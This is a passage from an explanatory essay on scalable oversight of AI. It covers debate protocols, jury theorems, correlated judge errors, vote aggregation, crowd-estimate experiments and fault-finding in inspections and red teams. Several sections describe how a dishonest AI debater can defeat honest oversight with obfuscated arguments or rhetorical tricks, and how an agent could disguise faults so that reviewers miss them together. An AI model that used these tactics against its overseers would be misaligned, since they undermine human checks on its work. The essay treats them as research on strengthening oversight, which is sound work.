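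Giving judges less text can even make them more accurate. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges chose the right answer more often when they saw only quotations than when they also saw arguments, because free argument made it easier for the dishonest side to persuade them. The online workers in Parrish and colleagues' earlier study also did best with quotations alone.

### Do longer debates help?

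If a lack of communication were holding judges back, longer debates should produce better verdicts. Khan and colleagues tested AI judges on debates of up to six rounds, and the judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly worse.

The number of rounds was the same in every experiment with human judges, but the length of the arguments varied. In one experiment, each argument had either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in all the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, so tripling the length can have changed it by only a few points at most. Even so, 44% of the judges who answered a survey thought more than three rounds would be useful.

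Debates can still be too short. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after a single round or right after changing sides, so the other debater had no chance to reply. They suggest requiring one more round in both cases. The extra round would fix this communication failure and take only a few minutes.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19, which people tend to feel more strongly about than an obscure science-fiction story. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, with scientific sources to cite, and the judge could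 ask questions.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The study had 507 participants across all its conditions.

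| Share of right answers | Single adviser, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped judges in both studies, but a single adviser didn't. Rahman and colleagues found that when a single adviser contradicted a judge who had been right, the judge's final answer was right only 49% of the time. Debate was especially good at keeping judges with mainstream views from switching from a right answer to a wrong one, which they did in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

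But judges were still wrong after 30% of the debates about COVID-19 and 42% of those about science and technology, compared with 50% for random guessing. Neither study had judges read the full evidence, so we can't tell how many of these errors a wider channel would prevent. Judges might not do much better with all the facts if they hold on to their first opinion, as Faulmüller and colleagues' participants did.

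AI judges are a useful comparison because they don't run short of reading time. Carro and colleagues found that, compared with judging without a debate, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%, even though Gemma had access to the full debates.

The way debaters present their evidence also affects the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side dwelt on an early piece of information, used jargon, reasoned badly on purpose, or argued at greater length. These rhetorical tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The real effect may be smaller, because the researchers kept only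 debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not be the cause of this large gap. There were only four stories, each always debated in the same order, so the two in which the correct side spoke first may just have been easier.

The 30% of people who correctly identified which side was using a trick were less likely to agree with that side. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other explanations. Liu and colleagues think it is worth testing whether telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, though these results don't prove that it would. A checklist would add almost nothing to the length of a debate.

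### Arguments too large to refute

Debate should become more reliable as debaters improve, and so far it has. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, for the same gap in skill, debate did best of Engels and colleagues' four oversight games, though like the others it worked less well against stronger systems.

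A more capable liar can also build an argument so large or complicated that nobody can find the mistake in it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this tactic, called an obfuscated argument, in 2020. It came up in Barnes's experiments without anyone having planned it.

Suppose Alice gives a 100-step argument that an AI system is safe. One step is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob is sure the conclusion is wrong, but when the judge asks him to point to the mistake, he has to guess. 99 times out of 100 he picks a correct step, and Alice wins. If the judge instead sided with Bob whenever he insisted that there must be a mistake, Bob could defeat every long argument, including the correct ones.

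If the judge could check each step in ten minutes, all 100 would take about 17 hours. This would then be a failure of bandwidth rather than computation, because a judge who spent that long reading could avoid it.

The serious version of this problem is computational. Suppose the false step is a claim that a certain 600-digit number is prime, and Bob wants to convince the judge by naming a factor. The factor might have 300 digits, or about 1,000 bits, which he could send in under two minutes at 10 bits per second. The judge could check it with a single division. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factor on an ordinary computer, and if Bob can't find it, a wider channel doesn't help him.

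In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues write that a dishonest debater can use a modest amount of computation to force an honest opponent to do an impossible amount. An earlier method avoids this problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large change to a program, that means documenting how and why every piece of code works, which loses much of debate's efficiency.

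### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Prover-estimator debate changes what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the mistake.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

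If Alice has hidden a mistake so well that she can't find it either, she can't reliably say which of Bob's estimates is wrong, and he wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates good enough for this without doing much more computation than Alice. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the first version's main theorem.

In a short debate, some correct arguments lose. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps that must all be true, and their chances of being true are independent. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. If he gives each step 99.9%, the argument has a 90% chance. Hardly anyone could defend choosing one of these estimates over the other, yet the verdict depends on that choice, so Alice may lose even if every step is true.

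Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates change slightly. Suppose Alice instead offers 100 independent tests, and her conclusion holds as long as 70 of them are sound. It then makes almost no difference whether Bob thinks each test is 90% or 85% likely to be sound. Alice needs only one stable argument for her claim, but if none exists, the method rejects the claim, much as Ought's step-by-step judges rejected more than half of the true claims they saw.

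For an AI developer, this could mean not releasing a safe model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one. They also think people should be suspicious of any case that depends on combining many imprecise judgements very precisely. A release committee could apply the same test to a safety case, without hearing more evidence, by asking whether the conclusion would still hold if each step were a little less certain.

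## Combining judgements without discussion

The judge of a debate reads a few hundred words before deciding. Voters each send only a single bit, but a group of them can decide far better than its members do alone. When that happens, slow communication can't be limiting the group.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right. His theorem assumes that *n* people vote on a question with two possible answers, that each is right with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. If *n* is odd, the majority is right with probability

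$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the chances of every outcome where more than half the votes are right. As long as *p* is more than one half, this probability rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%.

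| Reviewers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 97% |

Twenty-one reviewers can raise their accuracy from 70% to 97% by sending a total of 21 bits. However, each of them has to study the whole case. If the case is a log of 750,000 words, the 21 reviewers need about 1,100 hours in total to read it.

When *p*, each voter's chance of being right, is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, just as taking a majority vote over repeated answers makes a usually wrong AI model less accurate. Hidden profiles are a worse problem, because no method of counting votes can reveal facts that nobody has shared.

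Majority voting is also a bad way to catch faults that most reviewers miss. Suppose five reviewers each notice 40% of faults and raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions, independently of one another.

| Votes needed to stop the agent | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 92% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 66% | 2% |
| 3 of 5 (a majority) | 32% | 0.1% |

The majority catches fewer faults than one reviewer does, but requiring only two votes catches more faults than one reviewer and raises fewer false alarms. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) tested majority and quorum rules like these on radiologists' readings of mammograms. Every rule tested found more cancers and called back fewer healthy women than single radiologists did.

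The result of a vote can also depend on how the question is put. Say a committee of five will approve a model only if three safeguards all work. Three members each doubt a different safeguard, and the other two trust all three. If the committee votes on each safeguard separately, each passes by four votes to one and the model is approved. If it votes directly on the model, the model is rejected by three votes to two. The members hold the same opinions in both cases, so the difference isn't due to a failure of communication.

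### Judges who make the same mistakes

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't make their mistakes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists several things that can lead voters to err together, including misleading evidence they have all seen, concepts and methods they all learned, and even heat or noise in the room.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation *ρ* between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each judge's error has variance *σ*², the average of *n* judges has an error with variance

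$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of *m* independent judges has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Judges | Worth at *ρ* = 0.1 | Worth at *ρ* = 0.3 | Worth at *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

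When judges' errors correlate at 0.3, ten judges count as 2.7 independent ones, and no number of judges can count as more than 1/*ρ*, or 3.3. Adding 90 more judges would therefore add only about half an independent opinion. Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.1 count as more than a thousand at 0.3, so an organisation that can afford more judges should usually look first for people whose errors are less correlated.

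The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to majority votes. Suppose that four in five cases are ordinary and each reviewer gets 80% of them right, while the rest are misleading and each reviewer gets only 30% of those right. Each reviewer is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is now right 79% of the time, and a majority of 21 is right 80% of the time. A larger group can't do better, because it gets nearly all the misleading cases wrong.

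The encyclopedia's entry treats this as a general problem for jury theorems. People may be right more often than not overall, but they seldom are on every type of case. In AI oversight, a fault that an agent has disguised would be misleading to all reviewers, so they are likely to err together when it matters most.

Recent measurements of correlated error come from studies of AI models that grade other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges.

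*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of how shared errors can weaken a vote. At least one of 15 models chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Choosing better judges may help less than it seems to. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. People's errors may be more or less alike than models' errors, but reviewers who took the same course and use the same checklist probably share some blind spots, which more discussion wouldn't remove.

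### What each rule asks people to send

Organisations can combine judgements in cleverer ways than counting votes, usually by asking people to send slightly more.

| Rule | What each person sends | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One vote | The number of votes |
| Dawid and Skene | Votes on many cases | Votes weighted by each person's estimated reliability |
| Surprisingly popular | A vote and a guess about other people's votes | Which answer gets more votes than people predicted |
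| Delphi | An estimate, often with reasons, in several rounds | The average or median of the last round |
| Community Notes | Ratings of many notes | Support that the raters' viewpoints don't explain |

**Weighting by reliability.** *Making better decisions in groups* points out that giving reliable people more weight is often sensible. But someone has to work out who is reliable. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene found a way to estimate each person's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. In the example below, five reviewers each voted on whether to stop or allow each of six actions by an agent.

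| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | stop | allow | stop | allow | stop | stop |
| Ben | stop | allow | stop | allow | stop | stop |
| Carla | allow | stop | stop | allow | stop | allow |
| Dev | allow | allow | allow | allow | stop | allow |
| Eli | stop | stop | allow | allow | stop | allow |
| **Majority** | stop | allow | stop | allow | stop | **allow** |
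| **Weighted by reliability** | stop | allow | stop | allow | stop | **stop** |

A simplified version of their method starts by treating the majority's verdicts as correct. Ana and Ben then each have five right and one wrong, which is odds of 5 to 1. The others each have four right and two wrong, or 2 to 1. On action 6, multiplying the odds gives 5 × 5 = 25 for "stop" and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 for "allow", so the verdict changes to "stop". Against the new verdicts, Ana and Ben have no mistakes, and the others each have three right and three wrong, which is no better than chance. Another round changes nothing, so the calculation ends.

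Dawid and Skene's full method assigns a probability to every possible verdict instead of choosing one, and it estimates each person's rates of misses and false alarms separately. It needs many more than six cases.

Its main weakness is correlated error. If Ana and Ben agree because bad training taught them the same mistake, the method counts their agreement as evidence of skill. Hossain and colleagues recommend also checking judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers, which can expose shared mistakes.

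If someone already knows who the best reviewer is, consulting the whole group may not be worthwhile. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that pooled readings of spine X-rays were more accurate than the best reader's when the readers were about equally good, but less accurate when their skills differed too much.

The **surprisingly popular** rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predict. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed it in 2017 for questions that most people get wrong. One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predict, and the rule picks it.

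Suppose ten reviewers vote on whether an agent had permission to log in to a server. Six say yes and predict on average that 90% will say yes. The other four have seen evidence that the password was stolen. They say no but predict that 65% will say yes, because few colleagues have seen the evidence. On average, the ten predict that 80% will say yes, but only 60% do, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

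The prediction adds about seven bits to each person's message, and using it cut errors by about a fifth compared with a majority vote in Prelec and colleagues' tests. The rule needs some people to know the decisive fact and realise that others don't, so it can't help if Ana has seen the stolen password, Ben has seen the login, and neither knows what the other saw.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the **Delphi method** in the 1950s. Experts send anonymous estimates to a facilitator, who returns a summary, and the experts then revise their estimates. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate. The experts can still converge on a wrong answer if most of them started near it.

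**Community Notes.** The algorithm that ranks notes on X starts from everyone's past ratings. It models the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

$$r_{un} \approx \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the support that viewpoint doesn't explain, and it determines whether the note gets wide display. Nobody has to state their politics, because the algorithm infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom.

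For example, all 16 raters on one side of a political divide might find a note helpful, while none of the four on the other side do. A second note might get seven helpful ratings out of ten from each side. Overall, 80% of raters find the first note helpful and 70% find the second helpful. If the two viewpoints are −1 and +1 and the other terms are zero, *i*ₙ is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings. The second note therefore ranks higher, with 0.7 against 0.5 for the first.

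This rule protects against errors that people on one side share, but not errors that both sides share. It also suppresses accurate notes that only one side accepts. If AI reviewers split into optimists and sceptics, the rule would suppress a sound warning that convinced only the sceptics.

### Three experiments on talking first

People who hear each other's opinions may correct each other's mistakes or copy them. The results of three well-known experiments on numerical estimates seem to differ on which happens.

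| Experiment | What people exchanged | Effect on the group's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Numbers, in groups of 12 | No significant change |
| Becker and colleagues, equal connections | Numbers, in groups of 40 | Error of the mean fell by 10% |
| Becker and colleagues, one central person | Numbers, in groups of 40 | No reliable change |
| Navajas and colleagues | One minute of talk, in groups of five | The average of four groups had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people |

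In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for getting close. Between answers, students saw either the group's average, everyone's estimates, or no information about the others' answers.

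When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, which would mislead an official who relied on that range. Meanwhile, the students became more confident.

The result is less bleak than it sounds, because of an exact relationship between three averages of squared distances:

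$$\text{group's error} = \text{average individual error} - \text{diversity}$$

If two people guess 80 and 140 and the truth is 100, their squared errors are 400 and 1,600, with an average of 1,000. Their mean guess is 110, so the group's squared error is 100, and the diversity is 900. If both then change their guess to 110, diversity drops to zero and the group's error stays at 100, but each person's squared error falls to 100. So if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. Simon Farrell later reanalysed the data from the Zurich students and found that this had happened to them.

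*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment with 1,360 people, which Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, then revised their estimates twice after seeing the average estimate of the people connected to them. In some groups everyone had the same number of connections, and in others one randomly chosen person had many more. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's estimates.

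In the groups with equal connections, estimates became 43% less spread out, but the average individual's error fell by 23% and the error of the group's median by 12%. The control groups' means and medians did not improve significantly. People with accurate first estimates tended to change them less, so the others' estimates gradually moved toward the truth.

In groups with a central person, that person's first estimate determined whether the group became more accurate. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when the estimate pulled the group toward the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. The first estimate may have the same effect in a committee whose chair speaks first and to everyone.

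In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone had 20 seconds to write down each estimate. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on an answer.

Twenty people who each spend 20 seconds thinking and a minute talking use about 27 minutes of combined time. Collecting 20-second estimates from 1,400 people uses nearly eight hours, and the result was much less accurate. When people answered again, their estimates improved by less than 3% on questions their groups had not discussed, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the gain from discussion.

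One group of five was no more accurate than the average of five separate people's estimates. The benefit came from combining several groups, because discussion made estimates more alike within each group but less alike between groups. None of seven simple rules for combining the members' first estimates matched the groups' accuracy. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants mostly reported sharing arguments and reasoning together.

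In one minute, five people can say about 160 words between them. That improved the answers considerably, which supports the weak form of the bottleneck claim but fits poorly with the strong form, because it took so little communication. Neither conclusion carries over easily to questions that require hours of reading.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from what people exchanged. A number shows that someone disagrees, but not why. Someone who says the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a hundred-storey building gives the others a reason they can check.

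Becker's simulations suggest that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect an improvement as small as the one he found. The group's error in Zurich did fall slightly, though Lorenz and colleagues think this may be a side effect of showing students an average that was usually too high.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer a more general explanation. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues. Groups with one influential member did better when the first estimates included a few enormous ones, and groups whose members had equal influence did better otherwise.

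Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 120, and their estimates are 100, 110, 120, 130 and 5,000. The mean is 1,092. If the group gives extra weight to one person at random, there is a four-in-five chance that this person's estimate is close to the truth and moves the result toward it. If the estimates are evenly spread around the truth, the mean is already good, and giving one person extra weight will usually make it worse.

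Open discussion tends to give some people more influence than others, so its effect depends on the team's first estimates. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) finds that discussion sometimes works better than exchanging numerical estimates, as in Delphi, and sometimes worse, while exchanging estimates has a fairly stable effect. A team that can't predict what its first estimates will look like may prefer to exchange numbers.

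Enormous estimates also distort a group's arithmetic mean. In Zurich, the students' mean estimate of Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true value was 184. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates, was 132.

Estimates of AI risk often differ by similar factors. The concerned and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study ended with median estimates of 20% and 0.12% respectively. The ordinary mean of these is about 10% and the geometric mean is about 1.5%. An organisation that acts on any risk above 5% would therefore act only if it used the ordinary mean, and it could not work out from the forecasters' messages which mean to use.

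### Pooled diagnoses

Medicine offers better evidence about expert review, because doctors can judge the same case separately and researchers know the right answer. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where doctors and medical students rank possible diagnoses by likelihood.

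To pool the lists, they gave a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place, and so on. For instance, one doctor might list pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, another might list a clot and then asthma, and another might list heart failure and then a clot. The clot would get 2 points and no other diagnosis would get more than 1, so the clot would come first even though only one doctor thought it most likely.

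| Doctors and students pooled | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the top three | 62.5% | 75% | 80% | 85.6% |

Without discussing the cases, pairs of non-specialists were right in 77.7% of specialist cases, compared with 66.3% for single specialists in the relevant field. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* similarly found that eight non-experts together matched the average expert on images of skin. Non-experts' slow answers did not improve the result.

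These gains come partly from the kind of question asked. In a yes-or-no vote, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. Doctors who are wrong can name many different diseases, so points usually build up only for the right diagnosis. An oversight team might get some of the same benefit by asking reviewers to list the most likely explanations for an agent's behaviour instead of asking whether it is safe.

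*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 cases from the same platform with diagnoses from five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The study weighted each model by its past accuracy and gave all the physicians the same weight. Together the five models outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding even one physician made the result more accurate.

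Physicians could help because they made different mistakes from the AI models. Depending on the model, the AI left the right diagnosis off its list of five in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, a single physician had listed it about a third of the time, and a group of five physicians more than half the time. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did.

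These models are now old, and physicians added least to the best of them, so physicians may add less to current AI. But the reasoning still applies to oversight teams, where a person who is worse on average than an AI reviewer can be well worth adding if they catch faults it misses.

Every participant in these studies saw the same short summary, in which someone had already picked out the relevant symptoms and test results. Pooling separate judgements works well once that summary exists. The studies don't show how a team should produce it, although that step takes most of the reading time and is where someone may leave out the decisive fact.

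### When raters want different things

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. In Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 study of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the people whose ratings trained the model agreed about 73% of the time. Some disagreements arise because someone makes a mistake, such as overlooking a false statement, and others because two people understand the answers but want different things from a chatbot.

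Condorcet's theorem applies only if one of the options is correct. More raters can reduce the effect of careless mistakes, but they can't establish whether a chatbot should be blunt or tactful. A developer who keeps only the average rating can't distinguish an answer that everyone rates 3 out of 5 from one that half the raters give 1 and the other half give 5.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters apply different standards and the training data doesn't record which standard each rater used, the usual training method in effect follows the Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks it above another answer.

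| Ranking, best to worst | Raters |
|---|---|
| Full answer, answer with a warning, refusal | 60 |
| Answer with a warning, refusal, full answer | 40 |

The answer with a warning wins with 140 points, against 120 for the full answer and 40 for the refusal, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer the full answer. If the developer leaves out the refusal, which nobody ranks first, the full answer wins by 60 points to 40. The winner therefore depends on which other replies the developer included, and the final scores don't show that the raters disagreed.

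Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to the developer that raters may be applying different standards. Another approach is to collect enough ratings to see disagreement directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used language questions each labelled by 100 people, enough to distinguish questions with one clear answer from those that divide people.

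Better communication could help considerably here, even if the raters never talk to each other. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit and omits the reason for the choice. A rater could give the main reason in two more bits by ticking one of four boxes, labelled, for example, "false", "dangerous", "unhelpful" and "rude". Developers would still have to decide whose standards to follow, but they would know that they were making that decision.

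## Searching for faults together in red teams and inspections

Unlike raters, who judge answers they are given, a red team has to find the faults first, and one member can be enough to show that a fault exists. If 20 people test a model and only one gets it to reveal a password, the model still has a fault. The success of a search therefore depends on coverage, the share of the faults that at least one person finds. Talking during the search helps mainly if it stops people from all looking in the same places.

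### How much a crowd misses

Suppose a system has *K* faults and each of *n* testers hits one of them at random, with every fault equally likely. One tester misses a particular fault with probability $1-1/K$, and all *n* miss it with probability $(1-1/K)^n$. On average, the number of different faults they find is

$$K\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n\right)$$

With 100 faults, this gives:

| Testers | Faults found at random | Faults found if no two testers overlap |
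|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 63 | 100 |
| 300 | 95 | 100 |
| 500 | 99 | 100 |

If a system has 100 faults and each tester finds one at random, ten testers will rarely find the same fault, so they have little reason to coordinate. With 100 testers, about 37 of the finds are duplicates. Perfect coordination would prevent this, but testers can't divide up faults that nobody has found yet. Adding 200 testers who work independently raises the number of distinct faults found to about 95 without any more coordination.

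Coordination helps much more when some faults are where few people look. Suppose 90 of the 100 faults appear in ordinary conversation and ten appear only when the model writes computer code, which one tester in a hundred thinks to try. Without coordination, 100 testers find about 61 faults, only one of them in code. If a coordinator sends ten testers to try code, the group finds about 64 faults, including six or seven in code. It would take more than a thousand testers to find that many faults in code without the coordinator.

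The total number of finds hardly changes, so an organisation that counts only that would see little benefit from the coordinator. Giving the instruction takes a few seconds, but thinking of code to search is hard. If everyone overlooks the same place (a case of correlated error), more communication will not lead anyone to search it.

### What inspection meetings add

Software engineers have measured how much meetings add to a search for faults. In a traditional inspection, reviewers read a design or a program alone and then meet to discuss it. In 1993 Lawrence Votta found that about 5% of the faults from 20 design inspections at AT&T had first come up in the meeting, according to *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995). In a later study of more than 100 code inspections at the same company, the share was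 33%. Many of those meetings turned up no new faults, while some turned up as many as 80% of an inspection's faults.

Part of the gap may exist because some developers searched for faults while reading alone and others only got to know the code, leaving the search for the meeting. Even the 33% overstates what discussion achieved, because in the inspections with suitable notes, only 30% of the faults that first came up in the meeting followed a visible discussion. If those inspections were typical, discussion led reviewers to about a tenth of all the faults they found. They may have found many of the other faults raised in the meeting because they were looking at the code a second time.

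McCarthy and colleagues tested this with 21 graduate students in teams of three. The students inspected two documents describing what a control system should do, one with 42 known faults and one with 26. Every team had two sessions of up to two and a half hours.

| First session | Second session | Share of known faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Get to know the document alone | Meet to find faults | 19% |
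| Search alone | Meet to collect faults and find more | 23% |
| Search alone | Search alone again | 46% |

This experiment comes close to the cleanest test of the bottleneck claim, which is to give groups the same hours and have them use the time differently. Teams that spent the second session reading found about twice as many faults as teams that spent it talking. The experiment covered only 13 inspections, and McCarthy and colleagues treated it as a first run, too small for firm conclusions.

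*What Makes Inspections Work?* (Porter and Votta, 1997) reports that inspections without meetings also found more faults than those with meetings once the experiment included 27 professional developers. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) describes a separate experiment with 24 groups of three, in which meetings took significantly more effort but did not find significantly more faults. *Assessing software review meetings* (Porter and Johnson, 1997) reanalyses the two research groups' experiments within a common framework and reports many striking similarities.

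Meetings can even cause teams to leave out faults their members had already found. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared what the members of 31 teams had noted alone with what each team reported after meeting. The meetings lost more faults than they added, and the fewer people had noticed a fault beforehand, the more likely the team was to drop it. Groups in hidden-profile experiments similarly tend to neglect facts that only one member knows. A team can avoid this loss by submitting every member's list, which requires no discussion.

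When people search separately, their lists will contain more false alarms. Johnson and Tjahjono found that meetings were significantly better at removing these, and participants preferred them. Meetings also let a group make decisions. Members of a red team could therefore search separately and meet only to decide which of the faults they found are real.

These experiments are limited as evidence about AI oversight because every reviewer could read the whole document, which was at most 31 pages long, so one person could usually see a fault without help. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010) reports that only five of the 42 faults in one document turned up more often in inspections with meetings, and only one of those differences was statistically significant. Ana and Ben's break-in differs because neither of them read both halves of the evidence. The studies are evidence against the strong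 form of the bottleneck claim when a single reader can recognise the fault, but they don't show whether meetings help when the evidence is split between readers.

### Better ways to share a search

At Lucent Technologies, researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection team and observed 88 inspections over 18 months. Porter and Votta report that two reviewers did better than one, but four did no better than two. The size and function of the code and the choice of reviewers explained about half of the variation in how many faults the teams found. The way the company organised the inspection explained only 3%.

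In some inspections, two teams examined the same code, and they found few of the same faults. This suggests that both missed a lot. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If two teams working independently each find ten faults and have only two in common, the estimated total is

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{2} = 50$$

Together the two teams have found 18 faults, so about 32 remain. The true number remaining is probably higher if some faults are much harder to find than others, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. But comparing two lists takes only a few minutes and gives a rough idea of whether to keep searching.

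When a second team started only after the author had repaired the faults the first team found, the wait before the meeting doubled from about two weeks to four, because the second inspection had to be scheduled. A web tool at Lucent avoided these waits by dropping the meeting and showing the faults each reviewer found to the others almost immediately. In early results, it cut the time an inspection took by about 25% with no apparent loss of quality.

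Giving reviewers different jobs improved the search in an experiment with 48 students and 21 professionals. Reviewers who each looked for a particular class of fault, such as missing functions, found more of those faults than other reviewers did, and no fewer of the other faults. Reviewers with a general checklist did no better than those without one. They still had to discover what to report, unlike the trauma staff whose handovers improved with a checklist.

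Assigning each person a class of fault to look for takes one short conversation at the start. Sending ten testers to try code takes the same kind of coordination and has the same weakness, because someone has to know which classes of fault to assign.

### Red-teaming exercises

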